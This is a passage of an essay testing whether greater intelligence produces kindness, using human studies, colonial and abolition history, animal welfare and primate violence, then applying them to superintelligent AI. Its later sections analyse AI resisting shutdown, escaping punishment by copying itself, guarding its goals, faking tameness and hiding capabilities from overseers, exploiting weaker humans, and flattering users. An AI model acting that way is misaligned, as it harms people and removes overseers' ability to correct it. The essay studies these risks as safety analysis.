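*Too smart to be selfish?* compared students' choices in a dictator game with two measures of academic ability. Students with higher SAT maths scores gave more, but students with higher university grades gave less. In a series of smaller decisions about how to divide money, however, students with higher grades were more generous. Grades depend on effort and conformity as well as ability, which could explain some of the disagreement. Even so, if intelligence had a large effect on generosity, the results should be more consistent.

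Kanazawa and Fontaine summarise a study of Chinese schoolchildren that separates generosity from strategy fairly well. The most intelligent children were no more altruistic than their classmates in a dictator game. They also behaved no differently in the ordinary ultimatum game, where one child proposes how to divide some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. But they behaved more generously in a version where the two children swapped roles, so that a child who makes a mean offer may soon receive one.

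A study of groups points the other way. Participants contributed to a shared fund that paid out only if their group reached a target, after they had watched the group narrowly miss it twice. People who contributed more than their share had higher intelligence scores than those who contributed exactly their share or less. Kobe Millet and Siegfried Dewitte, who ran the study, suggest that intelligent people can be more generous because they find it easier to earn back what they give away. On that view, extra generosity depends partly on having plenty to spare. Scores didn't rise steadily with contributions, since people who gave exactly their share scored slightly lower than those who gave less, though that difference could easily be chance.

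### Does intelligence change what people want?

Experiments that temporarily reduce people's mental capacity come closer to showing cause and effect, because researchers can decide who gets the harder task. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues describe one in which groups of four played a repeated prisoner's dilemma while each player remembered either a two-digit or a seven-digit number. Those with the shorter number cooperated somewhat more in the early rounds, but fell into mutual defection faster during the last five. The evidence is weak, but this is what one would expect if people used their spare mental capacity to work out how many rounds were left. If the extra capacity had made them kinder, they should have kept cooperating until the game ended.

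Patience could also connect intelligence to cooperation, but the evidence is uneven. More intelligent truck drivers were somewhat more willing to wait for a larger payment, with correlations of about 0.13. In Al-Ubaydli and colleagues' experiment at George Mason University, intelligence was almost unrelated to patience, and patience didn't predict how often people cooperated. Patience can't explain much of the Warwick result either. Students there earned all their points within 45 minutes, so even an impatient person had little reason to prefer points from an earlier round. They needed to keep the later rounds in mind, which takes attention more than patience.

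One could still argue that cooperation that starts as calculation can become part of a person's character. At Warwick, high scorers took less time to cooperate than to defect, and Proto and colleagues think cooperation had become their default after the early stages. A person who has kept hundreds of bargains might start keeping them without checking whether they benefit. The truck drivers who repaid a stranger's $5, though they got nothing in return, may have brought a similar habit from ordinary life.

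The experiments don't show whether such a habit would persist without an incentive to cooperate. Researchers could test this by letting high-scoring groups learn to cooperate, then announcing one final round with a new, anonymous partner they would never meet again. If the high scorers still cooperated more than people who had never learned the habit, they would have acquired something closer to a disposition, but if they defected, they had been following the incentives.

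For now, the better-supported explanation is that intelligence mostly helps people see when cooperation benefits them and stick to it. It may also make them a little more generous in some settings, but studies of one-off games and giving have conflicting results even on the direction of the effect. Intelligence's effect on cooperation also depends on the partner being able to stop cooperating. If the partner couldn't stop, a player would get 5 points in every round by defecting, however much they valued future rounds, and a more intelligent player would notice this sooner.

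## How do the more capable treat the weaker?

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns people of roughly equal power. A neighbour can hit back, and a partner in a repeated game can stop cooperating. A superintelligence would deal with people who could do neither. The closest precedents are how stronger humans have treated conquered peoples, slaves and animals. They have often treated all three very badly, but they have also given up some of their advantages, most strikingly by abolishing slavery.

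The human cases are only partly about intelligence. The British settlers who landed in Tasmania in 1803 had better weapons and far more accumulated knowledge than the people already living there, but that doesn't mean they were individually cleverer. Conquest shows what people do with a large advantage in power. Comparing species is a more useful way to see whether cleverer minds are gentler.

### Conquered peoples

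In 1835, about 900 Māori, many with guns, landed on the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand. The roughly 1,700 Moriori who lived there had the same Polynesian ancestors, but had given up war centuries earlier. They met to decide whether to fight and kept to their law against killing. The better-armed newcomers killed more than 200 of them and enslaved the rest, and by the early 1860s only about 100 Moriori were still alive.

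Several thousand Aboriginal people lived in Tasmania when the British arrived. Settlers killed many of them, and disease killed others. In 1830 George Murray, the minister responsible for the colonies, warned that the extinction of the Tasmanians would leave a lasting stain on the British government's character. His concern may well have been sincere, but he was several months' voyage away and the settlers wanted the land. The colonial government deported most of the survivors to a smaller island, where 47 were still alive in 1847. The Aboriginal Tasmanians did not die out, because some of the women had children with European sealers.

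Many deaths after conquest were unintended. European diseases caused much of the population collapse in the Americas after 1492, and hardly any of the people who carried them knew how they spread.

Britain treated peoples somewhat better when they could fight back. It signed a treaty with Māori chiefs in 1840, when Māori owned thousands of muskets, but never signed one with Aboriginal Australians. Changed values may explain part of the difference, since British opinion had become more sympathetic to native peoples after the first Australian colony began in 1788. But Britain still signed no treaty with Aboriginal Australians after 1840. And when it had enough troops in New Zealand in the 1860s, it fought Māori and confiscated much of their land.

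### Why slavery and empires ended

Slave traders shipped about 6.5 million Africans across the Atlantic in the eighteenth century, more than three times as many as in the seventeenth. European governments gave up judicial torture during the same period. Growing knowledge and wealth at first expanded the trade by bringing better ships and more customers for sugar.

Britain then turned against the slave trade, and this is the best case for the optimist. In 1792, Parliament received 519 petitions against the trade with about 390,000 names. It banned the trade in 1807, and in 1833 passed an act to free some 800,000 enslaved people in Britain's colonies. The navy also spent decades intercepting other countries' slave ships. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the whole campaign cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for 60 years, and that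 about 5,000 Britons died in it.

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery when it stopped being profitable. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament banned the slave trade. If Drescher is right, many British people accepted a cost for the sake of strangers who could do nothing for them.

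Enslaved people also made slavery harder to maintain. In Jamaica, as many as 60,000 of them rebelled at the end of 1831, and the revolt persuaded some politicians that worse would follow if slavery continued. Parliament's generosity was also limited, since it paid £20 million in compensation to the slave owners and nothing to the people they had owned.

France comes closer to separating the effect of values from the effect of resistance, because the same government, with the same values, fought former slaves in two colonies and restored slavery only in the one where it won. After a huge slave revolt in Saint-Domingue, its richest colony, France abolished slavery throughout its empire in 1794. Napoleon reversed this in 1802. His troops crushed the resistance in Guadeloupe and restored slavery there, and it lasted until 1848. In Saint-Domingue, the former slaves and yellow fever destroyed his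 army, and in 1804 the colony became independent as Haiti, where slavery remained abolished.

Other emancipations had mixed causes as well:

| Case | Signs of changed values | Resistance and cost |
|---|---|---|
| British colonies, 1833 | mass petitions | Jamaican revolt |
| United States, 1865 | a large abolitionist movement | a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers |
| India, 1947 | a British government that favoured independence | decades of mass protest, and British war debts |
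| Portuguese Africa, 1974–75 | a United Nations declaration against colonialism in 1960 | 13 years of war, until Portuguese officers overthrew their government |

Values probably mattered most in the British campaign against the slave trade, because captives on a ship in mid-Atlantic posed no threat to voters in Manchester. They mattered least in Portuguese Africa, where the government ignored world opinion until its own army gave up. In most cases, new values made some of the rulers willing to stop, and resistance made it harder to carry on. People who couldn't resist a superintelligence would have only its values to rely on.

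Enslaved people could also argue their own case. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his freedom, published an autobiography in 1789 that turned many British readers against the slave trade. Animals can't argue their case or organise a revolt, so how humans treat them depends much more on what humans care about.

### Animals in human hands

According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, people now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. More than 75 billion of them are chickens, up from about 6.6 billion in 1961. That is around nine chickens a year per person, compared with two in 1961. Fish farms kill perhaps another 80 to 170 billion fish, though nobody counts them individually. Most farmed chickens and pigs live indoors in crowded conditions. Scientific advances in feed, antibiotics and ventilation made this practical, and rising incomes allowed people to buy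 more meat.

Laws to protect animals multiplied over the same period. Britain passed an early law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and most rich countries now have general welfare laws. The European Union banned the smallest cages for laying hens from 2012. In 2018, about 63% of Californian voters supported a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very tight confinement, although it was likely to raise prices. These laws are evidence that concern has widened, because animals have no political or economic power to demand protection.

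But the protection tends to be weakest where it would require the most sacrifice. The main American animal welfare law doesn't cover animals raised for food, and the government doesn't apply the humane slaughter law to chickens, which make up the great majority of the land animals Americans eat. Many people will vote for slightly larger cages, but in a 2023 Gallup poll only 4% of Americans called themselves vegetarian and 1% vegan.

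As with war, whether the treatment of animals has improved depends on the measure. A much larger share of people now live under some animal welfare law, but far more animals also live in conditions that those people would find distressing to watch. The number of animals in such conditions seems more useful for predicting how a stronger mind would treat a weaker one, because it reflects what happened to the weaker party.

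Whale conservation is less encouraging than it first appears, because most countries had little to lose by the time they stopped hunting. Whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century. Most whaling countries agreed to stop commercial hunting from 1986, and humpbacks in the western South Atlantic have since recovered from a few hundred to about 25,000. Knowledge seems to have helped end the hunting, because recordings of humpback song made whales popular in the 1970s. But by then whales had become scarce and other oils had replaced whale oil.

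Conservationists also usually aim to save species, not individual animals. They dropped poison across the island of South Georgia and killed all its rats to protect its seabirds. A superintelligence with a conservationist's values might make sure that humanity never died out but have no objection to killing most people.

### Do bigger brains make a species more peaceful?

Comparing species is a rough way to test whether intelligence itself brings peace. *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence* (Gómez, Verdú and colleagues, 2016) has the broadest data, covering causes of death in 1,024 mammal species. On average, members of the same species caused 0.3% of deaths, including infanticide. Related species tended to have similar rates, so the researchers could predict a species' rate from its position in the family tree. For humans, they predicted 2%, nearly seven times the mammal average.

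The high figure for humans comes from their evolutionary relatives. Killing members of the same species is common among primates, which have large brains for their size, and rare among bats and rabbits, which don't. It also appears to be rare among whales, which include the animals with the largest brains, though killings at sea are easy to miss. Meerkats, whose brains are far smaller than a monkey's, have the highest rate, with other meerkats causing more than 19% of their deaths, according to Why Evolution Is True's *The evolutionary level of human violence* (2016). A species' way of life did predict killing, with higher rates in species that live in groups and in those that defend territory.

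Rates of human violence also varied a great deal without a comparable change in the brain. Gómez and colleagues found that prehistoric bands and tribes were about as violent as the family tree predicts, while chiefdoms were more violent and states were less. They attribute the low rate in states partly to the state's monopoly on force, which Pinker also uses to explain much of the decline in violence.

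Cowl and Shultz's *Large brains and groups associated with high rates of agonism in primates* compared 45 wild populations from 23 species. Females of larger-brained species got into more conflicts per hour, even after allowing for group size. Conflicts included threats and making another animal move away, as well as fights. The females didn't have significantly more conflicts with any particular companion, and in larger groups each pair clashed less often. Cowl and Shultz suggest that primates evolved large brains more to cope with competition than to cooperate. With only 23 species, the pattern could change with more data, but it doesn't support the idea that larger-brained primates are more peaceful.

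Brain size predicts self-control, the trait that accounted for much of the link between low IQ and crime. *Survival of the Friendliest* (Hare, 2016) describes a study of more than 550 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds. In one task, an animal saw food inside a clear tube and had to reach round to the open end instead of grabbing at the plastic. Among primates, brain size explained up to 70% of the differences between species in such tests. But self-control can help an animal attack as well as keep the peace, for instance by letting it wait until its rival is alone.

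### Chimpanzees, bonobos and selection for friendliness

Chimpanzees often attack when the odds are heavily in their favour. *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies* (Wilson, Boesch and colleagues, 2014) covers five decades of records from 18 chimpanzee communities and four communities of bonobos, a closely related ape. Chimpanzees killed 152 other chimpanzees, including inferred and suspected cases, while bonobos had one suspected killing. Researchers had watched chimpanzees for much longer, but if bonobos had killed at the same rate per year of observation, there would have been about 33 cases.

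About two-thirds of the chimpanzee killings were attacks on other communities. In those where the numbers were known, the attackers typically outnumbered the defenders by eight to one. The highest rate of killing was at a relatively undisturbed site, which counts against some scientists' view that the killings were due to human interference, such as feeding the apes or cutting down their forest. Wilson and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees kill to remove rivals when doing so carries little risk. This is discouraging for anyone hoping that the strong will spare the weak, because the victims were safe to attack only because they were weaker.

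Greater intelligence probably does not explain the bonobos' restraint, since their skulls are smaller than chimpanzees'. Hare attributes this restraint to self-domestication, in which natural selection favours friendlier individuals much as a breeder would. Bonobos had richer and more reliable food, so females could stay together and defend each other against aggressive males. Females could then choose gentler mates, and over many generations males became less aggressive. In one experiment, bonobos with food could open a door for either a member of their group or a stranger, and they preferred to share with the stranger.

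A breeding experiment with foxes shows that selection for friendliness can work. For 45 generations, researchers bred the foxes that were least aggressive towards people and most attracted to them. The foxes became tame, and some developed floppy ears and white patches like those of dogs. Although nobody had bred them for this skill, their cubs also followed human pointing to find hidden food about as well as puppies do, and better than cubs from an unselected line. A kind of social intelligence came from friendliness, whereas the argument from human progress assumes that friendliness comes from intelligence.

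Hare thinks something similar happened to humans. Over the past 80,000 years, brow ridges have shrunk and faces have become shorter, as one would expect if males had become less aggressive. Human brains have also become slightly smaller in the last 10,000 years, as the brains of domesticated animals did. But skulls are indirect evidence of temperament, and changes in diet or climate might also have altered them. Hare still thinks intelligence matters, because large brains gave humans unusual self-control, but he argues that it produced tolerance only in combination with a friendlier temperament, which had to evolve separately.

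Hare argues that selection for that temperament made humans kinder to members of their own group and, as a by-product, crueller to outsiders who seemed to threaten it. The hormone oxytocin, for example, strengthens the bond between parent and child. In experiments, men who received it gave more money to their own group but became less willing to cooperate with outsiders who threatened the group.

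The evidence that bonobos are gentler than chimpanzees is mixed. In *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026) observed 189 apes in 22 zoo groups and found no overall difference in aggression between the species, even when they counted only physical attacks. Female bonobos attacked males more than female chimpanzees did. In the wild, one study found that male bonobos were aggressive about three times as often as male chimpanzees, while another found more physical aggression among chimpanzees. According to the University of Antwerp's *The “peaceful bonobo” myth may be overstated*, the zoo results raise doubts about self-domestication because male bonobos were about as aggressive as male chimpanzees.

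Despite these doubts, chimpanzees probably do kill more than bonobos. They mostly kill members of other communities, which a study of behaviour within zoo groups can't measure. *Origins of violence* (Majolo, Wakes and Ruta, 2026) also compared 100 kinds of primate and found that mild aggression was only weakly related to lethal aggression. So bonobos may squabble as much as chimpanzees and still be much less dangerous to strangers. It is now less certain whether this is because they were selected for a calmer temperament or simply because alliances of females keep males in check.

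### Has concern for outsiders widened?

An optimist can accept all of this and reply that the trend matters more than the starting point. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer argued that humans began by caring for their families and tribes, and that reasoning gradually led them to include other nations, other races and finally animals. On this view, conquest and factory farming happen because human moral reasoning is still incomplete, and a superintelligence would extend its concern much further.

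Biology gives this reply some support, because intelligence seems to widen concern for others. In *Science* in 2012, the primatologist Frans de Waal traced empathy to mammal mothers' care for their young. Empathy remains biased towards the group. Chimpanzees, for example, catch yawns from their companions but not from strangers. But people can also feel empathy for an enemy soldier or a stranded whale, even though it didn't evolve for that purpose. The more advanced forms, such as working out what help another animal needs, appear mainly in a few large-brained species.

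In de Waal's account, though, intelligence builds on a simpler response, in which one animal automatically shares another's distress. This also explains the most familiar case of the strong looking after the weak, which is parents' usual devotion to their babies. Mice are devoted to their young too, so the devotion doesn't come from being clever.

Concern can also shrink without any loss of intelligence. The chimpanzees of Ngogo, in Uganda, lived as one large community for the first two decades that scientists studied them. The University of Arizona's *Wild chimpanzees demonstrate rare instance of division and collective violence* (2026) reports that they began to divide in 2015 and had split permanently by 2018. One group then attacked the other, and at least 24 chimpanzees have died. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee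 Community* (2026) reports that many of the killers and victims had once been companions. People have also killed former companions in civil wars.

The human cases partly support the optimist's reply. Concern for distant people has widened over the past 250 years, and British abolitionists showed that it can outweigh profit. But knowledge and wealth also increased people's power to do harm, often before their concern widened. Europeans began shipping large numbers of African captives to Europe in the 1440s, more than 350 years before Britain banned the trade. Concern for chickens still has not caught up with people's power to harm them.

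How long moral progress takes matters as much as its direction. The descendants of people whom Europeans enslaved have seen slavery condemned almost everywhere, but most of the Tasmanians whom Murray worried about in 1830 were dead within a generation. Humans didn't make this progress by thinking alone. They needed Equiano's book and the revolts in Jamaica and Saint-Domingue, and many of them already felt some pity for the people they were harming. A superintelligence may therefore not get through centuries of moral progress in an afternoon, as an optimist might hope.

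## Can a human correlation predict the behaviour of other kinds of mind?

A correlation among people predicts how an AI will behave only if its causes also exist in the AI. Some of the causes that seem to make intelligent people less violent, such as having a career to lose, depend on how humans live. Others, such as learned norms, may well exist in an AI trained on human writing. But a superintelligence would have far more power than the people in the studies of crime and cooperation. Several causes of good conduct stop working once one side no longer needs the other.

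### What transfer requires

Transfer means using a relation found in one population to predict behaviour in another. As with exercise and the bicycle, it fails if the cause depends on something the second population lacks. If intelligence improves conduct through a mediator, such as self-control, the relation transfers to AI only under three conditions:

1. The AI has the mediator, or something that does the same job.
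2. More intelligence gives the AI more of it, as it does in people.
3. It pushes the AI's conduct in the same direction as a person's.

Suppose that intelligence affects crime only through self-control. In the simplest case, the correlation between intelligence and crime is then the correlation between intelligence and self-control multiplied by the correlation between self-control and crime. If, to use invented figures, the first is 0.4 and the second is −0.5, the result is −0.2, the typical correlation between IQ and crime. If AIs' self-control doesn't increase with their intelligence, the first correlation is zero and so is the result. If it does increase but mainly helps them wait for a safer moment to do harm, the second correlation might be +0.5, and more intelligent AIs would do more harm.

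The third condition can fail even among humans, because the effect of a lesson depends on the mind that learns it. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) cites research suggesting that therapy can make psychopathic criminals more dangerous, because they use their improved social skills to manipulate people. Other researchers are more hopeful about such therapy.

### Which causes might an AI share?

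Developers can often set an AI's patience directly. In reinforcement learning, they usually choose a discount factor, which plays the same role as δ in the repeated game and determines how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. They can give a clever system a low discount factor or a simple system a high one, so patience in AI needn't rise with intelligence. A patient AI isn't necessarily safer either, since it can wait years for an opportunity to do harm.

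Foresight is much more likely to carry over, because an AI can hardly be good at achieving goals in many settings without predicting the results of its actions well. But it improves conduct only if the agent foresees something it wants to avoid. A man who foresees prison may walk away from a fight, but in the ten-round game described earlier, a selfish player who thought far enough ahead had a reason to defect from the start.

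Predicting how other people will react may also take training with partners who adapt. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that developers mostly train AI as if the world were a fixed source of feedback, whereas real people and institutions change their behaviour in response to what an AI does. The students at Warwick learned to cooperate with partners who reacted to what they did. An AI could be very good at solving problems and still have little of that experience. Trivedi and colleagues think developers could do better by training and testing AI among partners who adapt, though they support their case with an argument rather than an experiment.

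Fear of punishment is harder to judge. Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that language models have nothing like it. An animal must keep finding food and avoiding injury to stay alive, and its values evolved around that need. A language model does nothing to maintain itself, and it stops if the power fails. Bostrom gives a reason to expect something similar to fear anyway. An agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to avoid being shut down even if it does not value survival for its own sake.

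If Heylighen is right, threats won't deter an AI, though it will also lack many of the motives that lead people into crime. If Bostrom is right, threats may work, but the AI will have a reason to escape from anyone who can carry them out.

An AI can have something to lose, in a sense, because developers can retire a model that misbehaves and customers can switch to another. This could affect which models stay in use, even if no model cares whether it does. It would have less effect on an AI that could copy itself to computers its developers don't control.

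Empathy is the most doubtful case. In de Waal's account, it begins with one animal automatically sharing another's distress, and a language model has no body to feel distress with. Heylighen attributes the model's sympathetic replies to training on billions of human conversations and to rewards for answers that people appreciate. Such a model might identify grief in a letter more reliably than most people can, but this ability doesn't imply kindness, since con artists can identify grief too.

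Engineers could try to build in a substitute for empathy. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training AIs to recognise human happiness and find it rewarding. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that he later withdrew the proposal because such an AI might alter people to make them as happy as possible, even against their will.

Learned norms are the best candidate for a cause that humans and AI share. Language models are trained on a vast number of human judgements about right and wrong, and developers train them further to follow norms that users expect. A more capable model should understand these norms better, and might recognise, for instance, that a salesman can mislead a customer without saying anything false. People, however, learn norms while they depend on the approval of those around them, and a child who hits others soon loses playmates. A model could learn what a norm requires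 without acquiring a motive to follow it when nobody is checking.

### How a trend can reverse or run out

Even a relation that holds within every kind of mind can reverse when we compare one kind with another, much as schooling and fighting did in the three invented towns. Imagine that a single test could measure the ability of people and of two designs of AI, and that somebody counted the harmful acts each individual committed in a year:

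| Kind of mind | Ability | Average | Harmful acts, same individuals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90, 100, 110 | 100 | 6, 5, 4 | 5 |
| AI design A | 190, 200, 210 | 200 | 11, 10, 9 | 10 |
| AI design B | 290, 300, 310 | 300 | 16, 15, 14 | 15 |

Within each row, people or systems with ten more points of ability commit one fewer harmful act, but from one row to the next, ability rises by a hundred points and harmful acts rise by five. Perhaps the more able designs control more machinery, or perhaps their developers were more rushed. With different invented numbers, both designs could be gentler than people. Nobody could tell from the first row alone, which covers only people, whether the designs would be more or less harmful.

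The first row also shows the danger of extending a trend beyond the observed range. If each extra ten points kept preventing one harmful act a year, a mind with an ability of 200 would commit minus five harmful acts a year. The line must bend somewhere, and data on people can't show where or in which direction. Similarly, children grow about six centimetres a year between the ages of 5 and 12, but a 110-centimetre five-year-old will not be over three metres tall at 40.

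The Swedish conscription records put everyone with an IQ above about 126 into a single grade, and a superintelligence would be much further above that grade than the grade is above the average. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) briefly makes this objection, arguing that the premise about human progress no longer supports the conclusion when people extrapolate it.

A trend can also reverse without any change in motives. The man in the earlier example stole when he gave the future a weight of 0.7 and went to work when he gave it 0.9, because at 0.9 a 20% chance of a punishment as bad as losing £1,500 outweighed the £240 he would gain by stealing. If he gave the future its full weight but was clever enough to cut the chance of punishment to 5%, the threat would count for only £75, and he would steal again. A study of people who couldn't lower their chance of punishment might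 find that intelligence prevents theft, but its results wouldn't show that the trend could reverse.

### Fox and Shulman's three routes

Fox and Shulman doubt that intelligence alone would make an AI kind, whether because it saw that kindness served its interests, developed a lasting kind disposition or came to value human welfare for its own sake. Fox sets out some of the reasoning in *Benevolence*, a LessWrong encyclopedia entry he wrote with other editors.

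People cooperate because they expect a favour back, want a good reputation, or live in a society that punishes cheats. These reasons apply only when others can help or harm them. The LessWrong entry therefore concludes that an AI has a selfish reason to be kind only while humans have roughly as much power as it does.

*Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) reports that Fox, in a talk that year, used people's treatment of animals, especially horses, to illustrate the limits of such kindness. The decline of working horses in Britain fits his point well, and it didn't require anyone to hate horses. Sotala and Yampolskiy quote the economic historian Gregory Clark, who writes that Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after engines had taken over much of their work. Clark says there was always some wage at which a horse could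 have kept its job, but that wage no longer covered the cost of its feed.

Cannon objects that the animal rights movement is growing, so people do help creatures that can't repay them. That is true, but campaigners mostly act out of concern for the animals. Their example supports the hope that an AI might value human welfare for its own sake, though it doesn't show that kindness to the weak benefits those who show it.

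A disposition could outlive the circumstances that produced it. Someone who keeps promises for the sake of their reputation may eventually feel uncomfortable breaking one. An AI might likewise adopt a trustworthy character because others will deal only with partners they can trust. But an AI that expects to outgrow its partners would gain more from a disposition that expires, or from convincingly imitating a trustworthy one. Humans find it hard to change their character at will, and their faces and voices often reveal insincerity. An AI that could edit itself might not have these limitations. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that the pressure on AIs to let others inspect them will last only as long as AIs need others more than others need them.

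An AI may also have a reason to avoid coming to value human welfare for its own sake. An AI that wants to make paperclips can predict that it would make fewer of them if it started caring about people. That would be a bad result by its present standards, so it has a reason to prevent the change, and greater intelligence would only help it do so. The LessWrong entry therefore describes such a change as unlikely in a sufficiently powerful AI.

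This reasoning is strongest for an agent with one clear goal. Bostrom himself notes that humans often let their goals drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those goals are, and that an agent might even have the goal of becoming more compassionate. Cannon points out that natural minds and existing computer programs both have competing goals. Aaronson suggests that ChatGPT's goal could be described as being friendly and helpful, predicting the next word, both, or neither. If advanced AIs turn out like that, they may not defend their goals as firmly as the paperclip-maker would, but their goals could then drift away from kindness as well as towards it.

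### When the stronger side can't be punished

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how unequal power undermines cooperation. In the earlier version, where players earned 3 points each for cooperating and 5 for betraying a cooperator, each player had to give the next round a weight δ of at least 0.5 for cooperation to last. This threshold assumes that the betrayed player can hold the betrayer to 1 point in every later round.

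Now let one side be much stronger, and call its score in each round after a betrayal *P*. Cooperating for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ) to the stronger side, and betrayal is worth 5 + *P*δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − *P*)

As the stronger side becomes harder to punish, *P* rises, and so does the required δ. In the last column, δ is only the chance of another round, for a player who doesn't mind waiting.

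| Stronger side's points per round after betrayal | Smallest δ that sustains cooperation | Average length of such a game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 rounds |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 rounds |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 5 rounds |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 21 rounds |
| 3 or more | none | none |

At 2.9 points, the threshold is 2/2.1, or about 0.95. At 3 points, the stronger side loses nothing by ending the partnership, so no amount of patience makes cooperation worthwhile. Greater intelligence could make an AI give the future more weight, but it could also make the AI harder to punish. Since δ can't exceed 1 while *P* can pass 3, the second effect eventually outweighs the first if power keeps growing. The Warwick experiments could not have detected this effect, because every student faced the same payoffs.

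Caring about the other side solves the problem in this game, even if the stronger side values each of its partner's points at only two-thirds of one of its own. But the care required rises with how much the stronger side could gain. If exploitation brought 50 points per round instead of 5, the stronger side would have to value each of its partner's points as much as nearly 16 of its own.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) develops both ideas in a model of bargaining over resources. Suppose people need 10% of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that doesn't care about them will leave them that much only if the output it would lose without their work, plus any damage they could do to it, exceeds 10% of its total output. As the AI becomes more productive, any fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller share of its output.

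When people have no such leverage left, only the AI's care protects them. Mohseni writes α for the weight the AI gives to human welfare, with the remaining 1 − α going to its own goal, and finds that people stay above their old standard of living only if

α ≥ κ*x*/(κ*x* + *b*)

Here κ is how much the AI can produce with all the resources, *x* is the share people need, and *b* is their welfare before AI, which is about 0.63 on the model's scale. If people need a tenth of the resources, α must be at least 0.61 when κ is 10, 0.94 when it is 100 and 0.99 when it is 1,000. The minimum α rises with κ because an AI that can produce more gives up more by leaving people the resources they need.

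The exact figures depend on the units chosen for each side's welfare. The rise towards 1 also depends on the AI having a goal it can never satisfy. An AI that wanted only a fixed number of paperclips would need much less care for humans. Mohseni accepts that an AI able to get everything it wants without touching what people have could leave them alone.

The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more hopeful. He assumes an AI that cares nothing for people and is too strong for them to punish, and he describes three reasons it might still hold back:

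- If several AIs compete, people can flee from the greediest, so each has a reason to take less.
- If a single patient AI rules everyone, it gains by leaving people enough to remain productive, as a far-sighted dictator does with taxpayers.
- If the AI has no long-term stake in people, they can refuse to produce more than they need to survive. It can't steal goods that nobody has made yet, so it may have to pay in advance.

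Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that people can't punish, escape or induce to care about the future. But all three of his restraints assume that people produce something the AI wants and can't make more cheaply itself. Mohseni assumes this will stop being true as AI improves, but acknowledges that new tasks for humans might keep appearing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that AI may resemble an invasive species more than a trading partner, since developers design it to do what people already do. Even if Thompson is right, he describes restraint without benevolence, like that of a medieval lord who had reasons not to starve his serfs.

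The economist Robin Hanson hopes that law would protect people from AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe an analogy in which younger workers could band together and take pensioners' savings, but don't. Young people, though, have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and an AI has neither reason to respect the arrangement. Somebody would also have to enforce the law against the AI, and Mohseni argues that if the enforcer is another AI, people are safe only if that AI cares about them.

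### Does it help that people make AI?

Bostrom wrote in 2012 that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. Developers have since built their most capable systems by training them on enormous amounts of human writing. That training is the best reason to think AI won't be as alien as an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

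Diamandis made this point too, and Heylighen develops it. A language model learns from texts full of judgements about what matters, so it absorbs human values along with human knowledge. Developers then reward answers that people like, and users abandon systems that aren't useful. Nothing in this process resembles the struggle for food and mates that made animals competitive, so Heylighen sees no reason to expect a desire to dominate.

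Heylighen also argues that intelligence can't work without values. A real situation contains too many facts and possible actions for any computer to examine them all, a difficulty known as the frame problem. Values let a mind concentrate on what is relevant. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis, which treats intelligence and goals as separable, does not apply to language models.

This shows that an intelligent system needs some values, but not that those values must be kind. A burglar looking at a street notices unlocked windows and ignores the flower beds, while a gardener does the reverse. Both have solved the frame problem well enough to do their work.

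Heylighen's account gives more reason to think that AI won't seek to dominate us than to think it will be kind. He says that language models have only "acquired preferences" and lack whatever makes biological values persist. A system selected to please its users might help one of them cheat a stranger. It might also be bad for the user, as Heylighen recognises. He describes chatbots that encouraged people's delusions because they had learned to agree with their users.

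The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compare the development of AI to domestication. People choose which AI systems to keep and copy, much as breeders choose which dogs to breed, and they can favour docile and obedient ones. The tame foxes in Hare's account show how well this can work. But the foxes became gentle because people selected them for it, and nobody had to make them cleverer first. Domestication is therefore a reason for optimism about AI that depends little on intelligence.

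Domestication also requires the breeder to recognise the trait they want. The fox breeders could watch how each fox behaved when a human approached. An AI might work out the purpose of such a test and pretend to be tame, which a fox couldn't do. In Mohseni's model, if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, every highly capable AI has a reason to hide its abilities, including those that mean well. And if AI became much more powerful than people, it could end up doing the selecting.

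### Would competition favour kindness?

In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2024) argues that evolution will push AIs towards cooperation, as it did humans. He imagines foragers whose luck varies. Those who share a large catch with an unlucky neighbour survive their own bad days because the neighbour shares in return, while those who keep everything eventually starve.

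The richer someone is, the less well-being they lose by giving away a given amount. If well-being rises with the logarithm of resources, as some studies of income suggest, someone with 100 units who gives one away loses about 0.01 points of well-being, while someone with one unit who receives it gains about 0.69. Vallstrom therefore expects minds to become more considerate as they grow wealthier. He suggests that this could explain why nobody has seen signs of aliens taking over galaxies, but another possible explanation is that there are no aliens.

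As evidence, Vallstrom cites research suggesting that people have become less violent and prejudiced as they have grown richer. Some of his other evidence points the opposite way. In dictator games, people give away a smaller share when the sum is larger, and in some experiments they lie more readily when they have more to gain.

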